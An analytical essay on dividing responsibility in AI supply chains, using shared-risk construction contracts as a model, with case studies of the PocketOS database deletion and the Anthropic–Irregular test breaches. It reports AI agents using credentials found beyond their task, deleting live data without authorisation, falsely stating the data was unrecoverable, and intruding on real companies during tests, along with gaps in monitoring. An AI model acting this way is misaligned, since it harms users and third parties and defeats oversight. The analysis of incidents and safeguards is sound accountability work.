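# Shared-risk construction contracts as a model for accountability in AI supply chains

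## How responsibility is divided in AI supply chains and in shared construction contracts

An AI supply chain is the group of organisations that build an AI system, connect it to other software and put it to use. When the system causes harm, each firm can point to a part that another made or controlled. Construction has the same difficulty. An owner, designers, contractors and suppliers contribute to one building under separate contracts, and they often dispute who must pay for what went wrong. Since the 1990s, some construction projects have replaced those separate contracts with a single one, under which the main participants share savings and cost overruns and largely give up the right to sue one another. Such contracts are a possible model for dividing responsibility among the firms behind an AI system.

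### Four roles in an AI supply chain

Take a travel agency that wants an AI agent to tidy its bookings. An AI agent is a language model connected to software through which it can act, for instance by sending messages or changing records. Four firms have a part in this one:

- The **model provider** trains the model and sells access to it.
- The **tool provider** sells the software that turns the model into a working agent, or supplies functions that the agent can call, such as "cancel booking".
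- The **resource owner** holds the data, accounts or computer systems on which the agent acts. Here it is the company that runs the reservation system.
- The **deployer** puts the agent to use in its own work. Here it is the travel agency.

Suppose the agency instructs the agent to remove duplicate bookings by matching names and dates. A father and son with the same name hold seats on the same flight, so the model identifies the son's booking as a duplicate and requests a cancellation. The tool provider's software passes the request on at once, because most of its customers want speed, and the reservation system accepts any cancellation with a valid key. The son loses his seat, although every part worked as its maker designed it. The reservation company had both dates of birth on file, but the tool provider's software never fetched them because nobody had told the tool provider that agents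 would use the function to find duplicates.

### Why responsibility fragments

No firm in this chain sees all of it. Each knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with, but seldom any others. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". The model provider does not know what the travel agency will ask of the agent, while the agency has no access to the model and little information about how the provider trained and tested it. Assessing a risk takes both kinds of knowledge, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm can do it reliably. They also expect better documentation of each component to be of limited help, because the missing information concerns the connections between firms.

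Firms steer a language model with a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives along with the user's request. Several firms in one supply chain may each add their own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each firm can see only the text it contributed, although the combined text shapes the model's output.

Even with better visibility, some faults would belong to no single component. Cobbe and colleagues note that statistical guarantees about separate components may fail once someone combines them, and that different firms may have tested their components against different threats. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, similarly argue that a risk from agents can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until the customer uses the system. Other risks stay hidden because a supplier keeps them confidential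 or does not know it has created them. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation". In this work, which Microsoft funded, they propose allocating responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while the regulated firm that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. That seems fair where the facts are clear, but in the case of the lost seat, somebody would first have to decide how much the missing date of birth and the instant cancellation each contributed, and there may be no good answer.

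Suppliers use their contracts to leave most of the loss with the deployer. They usually do this through a liability cap, which limits what one party can have to pay the other. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer can recover no more than the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or lost data. The customer must judge whether the outputs of Anthropic's models suit its purpose, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for features that third parties offer through its service. Anthropic promises to defend customers against outside claims only if they concern intellectual property, and the cap does not apply to that promise. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* likewise makes the customer solely responsible for all use of the outputs.

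Tool providers and resource owners write similar terms. Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. Its *Terms of Service* cap damages at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, and customers who turn on automatic code execution accept all the risks, including data loss. Companies with a separate master agreement have their own terms. Railway, a hosting company, also lists caps on damages in the summary of its terms.

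If the travel agency pays its tool provider $200 a month, a cap like Anysphere's comes to $1,200. If the agent's cancellations then cost the agency $50,000 in refunds and replacement tickets, the agency bears at least $48,800 of that, unless a court sets the cap aside. The agency also has no contract with the model provider if the tool provider is the one that buys access to the model. Cobbe and colleagues see this as a strategy by providers, who depend little on any single customer and so can impose standard terms that keep the technology under their control while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through its use. Providers may also disclaim responsibility because they cannot see what customers do with a model and so cannot price the risk.

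*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) gives the best picture of how far these chains extend. It uses a language model to extract who supplied, financed or worked with whom from more than 13,000 public documents, found by searching for deals involving 36 model providers since November 2022. The search found about 9,700 organisations, and the study kept the 4,520 that appeared at least three times. Some of the links are indirect. ByteDance, for example, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Counting only supply relationships, the map shows 924 organisations downstream of Anthropic at two steps and 852 downstream of OpenAI. Two steps is about as far as Cobbe and colleagues expect a firm to see. Among companies, the best-connected tenth hold about 80 per cent of all ties. A few providers are therefore part of many chains at once, which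 gives them little reason to negotiate special terms with any one deployer.

The map is less useful for working out who bears a loss. Cen and colleagues worked from news articles, press releases and company blogs, which seldom disclose contract terms, and their choice of starting firms makes the coverage densest around large model providers. The extraction looks sound. Of 50 relationships they checked by hand, 45 matched the source in every field, four had sources they could not check, and one had a wrong status. They write that responsibility "becomes fragmented" when many organisations jointly produce a system, but they offer this as a reason for making the map and did not measure it.

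### The ordinary construction chain

A building project traditionally has a similar chain. The owner, who commissions and pays for the project, hires a designer. After the designer completes the drawings, the owner invites bids, and the winning main contractor hires subcontractors for specialist work. Each contract has two parties. The ventilation subcontractor has no contract with the structural engineer, just as the travel agency may have none with the model provider.

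This sequence, known as design-bid-build, delays the discovery of problems. Ashcraft (2022), in *Transforming project delivery*, explains that bidding requires a complete design, so builders and suppliers take no part in the design work. If a ventilation duct and a steel beam are each correct on their own drawings but need the same space, the clash may go unnoticed until somebody tries to install the duct.

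Fixed-price, or lump-sum, payment makes matters worse because the contractor keeps whatever it saves, and any extra payment it wins comes from the owner. *Project Alliances* (Jones, 2001) describes the effects of these opposed interests. Firms spend time and money documenting their positions in case of a later dispute. When a problem appears, they look for someone to blame before they look for a solution, and in negotiations each tries to shift risk onto the others. The contractor has a reason to cut costs even if the work suffers. Penalties for late completion secure at most the contractual minimum, and the contractor gets no reward for a better result.

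A subcontractor who notices a clash between drawings early has a reason to hesitate before reporting it. Reporting it may support a claim for extra payment if the engineer's drawing is wrong, but it means admitting fault if the error is in the subcontractor's own drawing.

### One contract for all the main parties

A multiparty contract replaces this chain with one agreement that the owner, the main designers and the main builders all sign. They sign before or during design, so that builders can correct the drawings while changes are still cheap. Together they agree on a target cost, against which they later measure savings and overruns. In an alliance, the type of multiparty contract that Jones describes, the owner therefore has to choose its partners largely before anyone has named a price. It judges them by their past results, safety record, staff and understanding of how such a contract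 works.

The owner then reimburses the direct costs of the work, with some or all of the firms' overheads, and the firms open their books so the others can check the figures. Each firm's profit grows if the project finishes below the target cost and shrinks if it finishes above, so a firm can no longer do well out of a project that goes badly for its partners. The formula for this gain share and pain share varies from one contract to another.

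A board with members from every party runs the project. In the alliances Jones describes, the board must decide unanimously, and he advises against any procedure for breaking a deadlock, so that the members have to settle the matter themselves. The parties also agree not to claim against one another except in listed cases, which is called a no-blame clause. Jones names wilful default as the standard exception and insolvency as a possible one, though the wording of these clauses varies widely.

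The no-blame clause stops a firm whose profit is shrinking from suing a partner to recover it, while putting profit at risk ensures that a careless firm still loses money by its mistakes. Together they create pooled liability, in which the parties share losses in agreed proportions, whoever caused them. Suppliers and subcontractors who have not signed the alliance contract usually work under conventional contracts, so the old incentives still apply to them unless they join a "sub-alliance" on shared terms.

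The alliance began in the oil and gas industry, spread to mining and then to public works and buildings, and is now common in Australia, New Zealand and Finland. Its North American relative is integrated project delivery, or IPD. Ashcraft, who has structured more than 150 IPD projects, traces it to two groups in the early 2000s. One group wanted to apply Toyota's waste-cutting methods to construction, found that existing contracts made the necessary collaboration too difficult, and wrote an agreement in which the main firms pooled their profit and managed the project by consensus. The other, a group of Californian architects, was studying how project structure hindered the use of new digital design tools, and also concluded that the industry needed a new kind of contract. The two forms share most of their elements but differ somewhat on claims. An alliance aims to exclude nearly all claims,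 whereas the standard list of IPD elements that Ashcraft reproduces includes only "reduced liability" among the members who share the risk, so an IPD contract can still allow some claims.

Partnering sounds similar to a shared-risk contract but is much weaker. The client and contractor sign a charter of good conduct that commits them to trust, fairness and common goals, and they keep the standard construction contract in force alongside it. The charter is not legally binding and does not change who pays, so the contractor on a lump-sum job still bears any cost overrun alone. Jones also reports the criticism that, by putting good conduct into a non-binding document, the parties may seem to deny any legal duty to act fairly.

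### Who pays, who shares the loss and who looks for faults

A shared contract can change how firms divide a loss among themselves without changing who pays the injured person, and neither determines who has reason to look for faults. These three questions have different answers in the construction cases, so they are worth considering separately.

The son who lost his seat is a third party because he signed none of the contracts between the firms. Liability caps and no-blame clauses bind only the firms that agreed to them, so general law determines whom he can sue and for what kinds of loss. If a defective product had physically injured him, for example, European product liability law would let him recover full compensation from any one of the liable firms, but that law does not cover a purely financial loss such as a cancelled seat. The parties to a multiparty contract cannot waive his claim,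 but they can agree which of them will pay it. Jones lists third-party liabilities as a separate item among an alliance's commercial terms.

Contracts mostly determine how the firms then divide the cost. If the travel agency has paid for a new ticket, it may have recourse, the right to recover a share from the other firms responsible. In an ordinary AI supply chain, it would have to prove those firms were at fault, and their liability caps would then limit what it could recover. Under pooled liability, the agency would collect the agreed shares without having to prove who caused the mistake.

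Pooling losses does not automatically give firms an incentive to look for faults. Suppose a safeguard against matching names would cost the tool provider $10,000 to build and would prevent $20,000 of losses. With its liability capped at $1,200, the tool provider has no financial reason to build it. If the four firms split their losses equally, the tool provider would still spend $10,000 to save itself only $5,000. But if they also split the cost of the safeguard, as firms in an alliance do with reimbursed costs, each firm pays $2,500 and saves $5,000, so all four should want it built.

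The no-blame clause in a shared-risk construction contract could either help or hurt the partners' chances of finding problems. It encourages firms to report their own mistakes, because doing so no longer gives their partners evidence for a claim. But it also removes the threat of a lawsuit from firms that never look for mistakes, and the partners cannot easily tell from open-book accounts how carefully each firm looked.

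## PocketOS, April 2026: an AI agent deletes a company's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to take bookings and payments and track their vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on that software deleted the company's live database and, as far as anyone could tell at the time, every recent backup. A different firm filled each of the four roles in the supply chain. Anthropic was the model provider, because the agent ran on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere was the tool provider, because its product Cursor turned the model into a coding agent. Railway, which hosted the database, was the resource owner, and PocketOS was the deployer.

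### The deletion and the recovery

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning its login details did not work, and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that Railway attaches to a database. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that serves as a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

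PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too.

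On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had any record of these drivers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so all bookings and accounts created since then were missing. Crane spent the day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose PocketOS accounts no longer existed, and Crane expected this to take weeks to fix.

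Several press reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, describe a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote that 30 hours had passed since the deletion without a clear answer from Railway about recovery. By then the rental firms were already working again, with large gaps in their data. Accounts also differ on the date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies the deletion happened on Saturday, but Crane refers to a Friday afternoon and to 23 April as the day before.

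On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. If so, it took most of the two days to reach somebody who could start it. Crane's post is confusing on this point, because he quotes a reply from Cooper soon after the deletion and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

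### How much rests on one account

Railway published its own account the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the central facts: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the request was valid, and the deletion ran immediately. He disagrees with Crane about the tokens and the backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers four levels of access, the narrowest limited to a single project, and PocketOS's token had the widest. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work needed. Railway also keeps backup copies at another site in case of disaster. The deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but PocketOS had no way of knowing that.

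The other details come mainly from Crane: what the agent was working on, how it came to look for a token, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and how badly the rental firms suffered. Abdelwahab repeats some of them, but Railway saw only the request that reached its servers and probably learned the rest from its customer.

The agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model generates such an answer afterwards from the text of the conversation, so the answer may not describe what caused the earlier action. It is plausible that the agent made this guess, but its "confession" does not prove that it did.

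The confession also makes PocketOS's instructions look stricter than they may have been. The rule the agent quoted in it forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that the agent reportedly had instructions not to touch production, but Crane quotes no such instruction. Their main argument is that an instruction is no barrier if the agent can still reach a working credential, which holds regardless of the instruction's wording. They give the incident their lowest score for control because no technical measure kept the agent away from the token or the backups separate from the data.

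### What each firm knew beforehand

Anthropic had seen this model take credentials without asking. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests and known faults, describes a case in which the model needed to log in to the code-sharing site GitHub. Instead of asking its user, it searched an internal system, found a token it had identified as somebody else's, and used it. In another case, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted from its user's account.

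The same document reports that Anthropic ran the model through more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes, and found it more cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor. On tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface, however, the model worked around obstacles without approval more often than earlier models, even when the system prompt discouraged it. A tool provider who read all this, including the passage on tokens on page 95, would have had reason to worry about stray tokens and less reason to worry about deletions.

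Anysphere had warnings from its own users. In a 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a user reported that the agent had erased a database for the second time, despite standing instructions. A reply, whose writer may have worked for the company, advised people never to give an AI tool write access to production data, because no set of rules would prevent this.

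*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares PocketOS with two earlier cases in which an agent deleted a hosting customer's database. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and then wrongly told the user that the data could not be recovered. In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automatic snapshots, and Amazon's support staff found an internal copy a day later. All three customers were lucky to get their data back from copies that the platform held, and these recoveries may have made the danger look smaller than it was.

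Railway knew that deleting a volume through its dashboard worked differently from deleting one through its API, the interface that other software uses. A person who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but an API request took effect immediately. Railway was also trying to attract customers who used agents. According to Crane, it promoted a new service for connecting agents to Railway the day before the deletion. PocketOS's agent did not use that service, which relies on short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools.

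Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API within days, and its *Changelog #0288* gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

| Firm | What it controlled | What it knew | A cheap precaution | What it said or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
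| Anthropic, model provider | The model's training and the advice it gave to tool providers | The model sometimes used tokens it had found without asking | Advise tool providers to require approval before the model uses a token it has found | No statement found by Tom's Hardware |
| Anysphere, tool provider | Cursor's system prompt and its checks on commands | Users had reported that agents erased databases despite instructions | Require a person to approve any request that deletes remote data | No statement found by Tom's Hardware |
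| Railway, resource owner | Tokens, the API and the storage of backups | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo | Apply the same delay to the API | Restored the data, added the delay, promised to make token choices clearer |
| PocketOS, deployer | The agent's task, the computer it ran on and the company's own backups | A Railway token was on that computer, though by Crane's account not what it could do | Keep the token away from the agent and a recent backup with another host | Admitted that having the key on the computer was a mistake |

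Some of these precautions were more certain to work than others. Railway's delay would have made this deletion reversible whatever the agent did, and Railway had already built it for the dashboard. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited the loss to a day or so of bookings. Anthropic's advice might have changed nothing if Anysphere had ignored it.

The relevant knowledge was spread across the firms, as in the case of the lost seat. Much of it was public, but nobody had the job of putting it together.

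Deletions of this kind have continued. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents, 67 of them involving coding agents. It classes 27 as "unchecked authority", where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower access.

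### What the terms of service leave to recover

No court has ruled on the PocketOS deletion, so this section interprets the published terms, though the firms may also have signed other agreements. ConductAtlas, which tracks published terms, dates Anysphere's to 13 January 2026, so they were in force at the time of the deletion and governed PocketOS's use of Cursor unless it had a separate master agreement.

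Under those terms, Anysphere supplies Cursor "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including any that the service will be error-free. It excludes liability for lost profits and goodwill, and caps its remaining liability at six months' fees or $100. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that since June 2025 users have also borne all the risks of relying on the tool's suggestions.

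PocketOS's position would be even worse if it had switched on automatic execution and so accepted the risk of data loss. Crane does not say whether it had. If somebody at PocketOS approved the command instead, Anysphere could argue that this person could have stopped it.

PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, assuming it reached Claude through Cursor's account. It could try suing for negligence without one, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such cases. European product liability law would not help either, since it does not cover data used for business. Anthropic's direct customers would have little more recourse, because Anthropic disclaims all warranties and its liability cap applies to claims for negligence as well as breach of contract.

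On the facts, PocketOS's best claim is against Railway, which sold volume backups as protection but stored them where one request could delete them along with the data. But Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and its terms cap damages. Railway then restored the data, which leaves PocketOS with the cost of two days' disruption and the cleanup. A court might award something for staff time, but lost business is much harder to recover under terms of this kind.

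A driver who found no car waiting would complain to the rental firm, which could claim only against PocketOS unless it sued a company with which it had no contract. PocketOS would therefore bear most of the losses. Leung and colleagues treat its liability to the rental firms as depending on the level of service its contracts promised.

If a rental firm did sue Anysphere, PocketOS could end up paying more. Anysphere's terms require customers to indemnify it, or cover its costs and losses, if a claim arises from their misuse of the service or breach of the terms. Anysphere would first have to show that leaving a token within the agent's reach was misuse, which is debatable. Anthropic requires a similar indemnity for claims about the data a customer submits or about use that breaks its policies.

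Insurance could pay PocketOS sooner, but it would not shift the loss to the suppliers. An insurer that pays a claim can usually pursue the suppliers in its customer's place, a right called subrogation. Leung and colleagues point out that suppliers' liability caps and refusals to hand over records weaken that right. They expect insurers to respond by charging more or declining coverage. They also note that cyber policies commonly require backups to be isolated from the data they protect. As PocketOS understood it, its recent backups were on the same volume as its data.

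### Contracts with several AI suppliers

A larger customer can negotiate its contract, and Leung and colleagues recommend clauses that require each supplier to disclose which version of a model it runs, keep logs, cooperate after an incident and produce its records on request. They think a fixed record of the version, settings, prompts, tool calls and outputs should usually be enough without a copy of the model itself, unless the parties dispute how the model behaves.

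Such rights bind only the firm that agreed to them. If PocketOS had negotiated a right to audit Anysphere, it could have inspected Cursor's logs and approval settings. It could have inspected Anthropic's records only if Anysphere had obtained a matching right from Anthropic and agreed to use it on PocketOS's behalf. An audit of the tool provider will therefore explain less of a failure that depends more on the model.

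Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for companies that do not use the standard terms, does at least mention firms further up the supply chain. It defines the outside suppliers of AI models and cloud hosting behind Cursor as "Key Technology Providers". Railway would not have been one of them, because it hosted PocketOS's database and had no part in delivering Cursor. Even a well-drafted agreement between PocketOS and Anysphere would therefore have left out the firm that could have saved the data by delaying the deletion.

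Customers in other industries who depend on a chain of suppliers often hire a prime contractor, a single firm that answers to them for everybody else's work. Anysphere is the obvious candidate here because it built the agent and supplied the model, but PocketOS had chosen Railway itself, and Anysphere had no say over Railway's tokens or backups. Anysphere would also have struggled to pass the loss on. Anthropic's liability cap of 12 months' fees might be generous for a customer that buys as much as Anysphere, but the standard terms would still exclude lost data and lost profits. Anysphere would be insuring the whole chain at its own expense for a customer that might pay a few hundred dollars a month, so it would have to charge far more or refuse.

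In practice, PocketOS bore a prime contractor's burden without the authority. It had chosen the suppliers and answered to the rental firms, but it could not make any supplier change its design. A shared contract would have divided the loss among all four firms and given them a forum for deciding on precautions together.

### Was PocketOS alone responsible?

Many readers of Crane's post blamed PocketOS, and they had good reasons. PocketOS let an agent work freely on a computer that held a key to its live systems. Its only backup outside Railway's volume was three months old, although Railway's documentation explained what would happen to backups inside the volume if it was deleted. Tokens with narrower permissions were available. Cursor's own forum had included advice to keep AI tools away from production data since the previous year, and any experienced engineer would have said the same.

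There is an economic argument for the same conclusion. Only PocketOS knew that the agent and the token were on one computer and how much its customers depended on the data. Anthropic and Railway serve too many customers to check each one's arrangements. If the deployer pays for every loss, it has a strong reason to keep proper backups, and nobody has to spend money arguing over how to divide the blame. Suppliers can then keep prices low for careful customers, who don't have to cover the losses of careless ones.

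In a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane accepts that having a production key on the computer was PocketOS's mistake, but he compares the suppliers' safeguards to airbags that a driver has paid for and that turn out not to exist. The comparison fits Cursor better than Railway's backups. By Crane's account, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, whereas Railway had disclosed the weakness of its backups, though not prominently.

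A better answer is that PocketOS could only be careful with a key it knew to be dangerous. Crane says he had no idea a token for managing domains could delete a database, and Railway has admitted that its process did not make this clear. PocketOS's failure to keep a recent copy elsewhere is harder to excuse, and it seems right that PocketOS should bear a substantial part of the loss for that, though not necessarily all of it.

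Making the deployer pay for everything also gives the wrong party the incentive to make some repairs. Thousands of customers can each learn about token permissions and arrange separate backups, but some won't. Railway could protect all of them with one change to its API, but its contracts gave it little financial reason to make that change quickly as long as customers carried the loss.

Railway made the change within days, without a lawsuit, which suggests that concern for its reputation can push a supplier to fix problems, partly as liability would. Cooper told ABC News that the wider improvements he was discussing with Crane were already in development. But Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of that week, and a small company whose complaint nobody shares has much less leverage.

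## Anthropic and Irregular, 2026: tests that reached real companies

Anthropic hires Irregular, a security company that tests AI models before their release, to build exercises that measure how well Claude models can attack computer systems. The two companies worked closely together, whereas PocketOS had little contact with its suppliers before its database disappeared. Even so, neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed a dangerous fault for months.

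In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a secret hidden on another machine. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular's test environment did have internet access, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither firm knew this. While searching for the secrets, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems and took login details and other data. One model stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, but others carried on.

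The danger came from combining the two firms' work. Anthropic's prompt was inaccurate because Irregular had not sealed the environment. The prompt also set no limits on where to search, and in one exercise Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had listed which systems were off limits.

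It is still unclear why the connection was open. Anthropic attributes it to both a "misunderstanding" between the firms and a "misconfiguration". The first suggests that the firms had different ideas about whether the test should be online, and the second that both wanted it offline but somebody set it up wrongly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the access unintentional but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need the internet. The company plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers, so the existing records were probably not clear enough.

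### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic's routine checks missed the incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the end of the search's second day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The first two it reached had not noticed the incidents.

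This first review was fast, but the AI agents Anthropic used to search the records missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further case as serious.

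Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. On 29 July it told OpenAI that the same kind of fault had let an OpenAI model attack a real website, as OpenAI (2026) reported the following week. Meta confirmed a similar breach on 5 August. In late July, Irregular told Google that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google did not make this public at the time, and the Wall Street Journal revealed it in September.

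The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls this "a single point of failure", which seems right because mistakes at one supplier affected four competing companies. But a shared supplier can also pass on warnings, as Irregular did when it alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If anyone at either firm had noticed the January incident, Irregular could have checked its other tests before the breaches in April and May.

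### Logs that nobody had the job of reading

The evidence had been in the firms' records since January. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier work on monitoring had missed "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents in the first review involved six runs. If Anthropic had checked one run in a hundred at random, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six.

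Irregular gives several reasons why its staff missed the incidents. A typical job involves thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The models are supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Security experts interviewed for The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* were unimpressed. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said that handling such logs was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". The critics have the better argument, at least for tests that should have been offline, because any contact with an outside address is then a warning sign and nobody has to decide whether a particular attack belongs to the exercise. Anthropic also found three incidents within two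 days of starting to look.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in an exercise that began on 25 July, and some of them acted outside the permitted network. By OpenAI's account, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, the January incident in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for about seven months, though the traffic in the institute's exercise may have been easier to spot.

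Anthropic and Irregular each probably had enough in their own records to see that something was wrong, whereas at PocketOS no firm had all the relevant facts. Anthropic acknowledges that both firms could have read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that somebody should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began. When two firms can both make a check, each may leave it to the other, though neither firm has said that this happened.

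### Responsibility without blame

Anthropic wrote in July that many factors had contributed to the incidents and that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it would plan its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In a blameless postmortem, a practice from software engineering, colleagues reconstruct a failure without punishing whoever made the mistake, so that people have less reason to hide things. Anthropic extended the practice to a supplier, Irregular, whose spokesperson in turn praised Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

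Anthropic's statement has a similar aim to a no-blame clause in a construction contract, but it does not waive any claim against Irregular or divide the cost between them. It is useful because Anthropic can start repairs without first settling who was at fault. If both partners work this way, they will duplicate some checks, but that is better than neither partner doing them.

Meta was less generous, with its spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic's wording also shifted. By the end of August, the company was describing a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment" and denying that its internal security had contributed.

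In September, however, Anthropic accepted more of the responsibility. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as intended. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

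These results complicate the reading in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, which treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as separate model failures. A sealed environment would have prevented the harm, but a more cautious model would have limited it.

A company in a legal dispute with Irregular would have had good reason to keep such findings private, because they shift some of the fault from the test environment to the model. Anthropic's disclosure of them is the best evidence in the case that a blameless approach helps firms find defects, but it is far from conclusive, since Anthropic was also under public scrutiny and had agreed to let METR investigate.

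Irregular's review was much less informative. It did not give the total number of incidents or their dates, or name anyone responsible for the corrections. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had offered three different explanations for the clash of names: its background check had failed, the real website was little known, and new websites can appear after a test is written. Repeated checks, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would directly address only the last. A firm that does not have to fear blame ought to be able to give more detail than this.

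Irregular also wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. The Record lists only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as having commented by then. A supplier that depends on a few large customers has a reason to protect their secrets as well as its own. Partners who are lenient with each other may therefore delay telling outsiders what happened.

### New rules for outside testers

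Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Tests run offline by default, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The tester must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target often tries another way to finish. Prompts must state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works as an instruction if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.

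During the test, an automated monitor given the permitted scope must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic follows the same rules for its own tests and has added software that blocks escape attempts. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning.

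Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had gone further and cut off internet access entirely until it had a new process for containing models. Irregular is also expanding its manual review of what models do and setting up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how partners notify it of incidents.

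Under the new rules, someone must now monitor the logs. The outside tester has to do much of the work, even though Anthropic said it would act as if it alone were responsible. It is unclear from these announcements who will pay for it. In a construction alliance, the parties would treat the extra checks as a shared project cost.

### Companies that had signed nothing

The organisations whose systems the models entered had no agreement with Anthropic or Irregular about these tests and had not consented to being targets. Anthropic has not named them, which protects them but makes it hard for others to learn how much harm they suffered. It said in July that it was helping the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage, and in September that it had notified everyone affected. TechSpot noted that month that none of the AI companies had publicly apologised.

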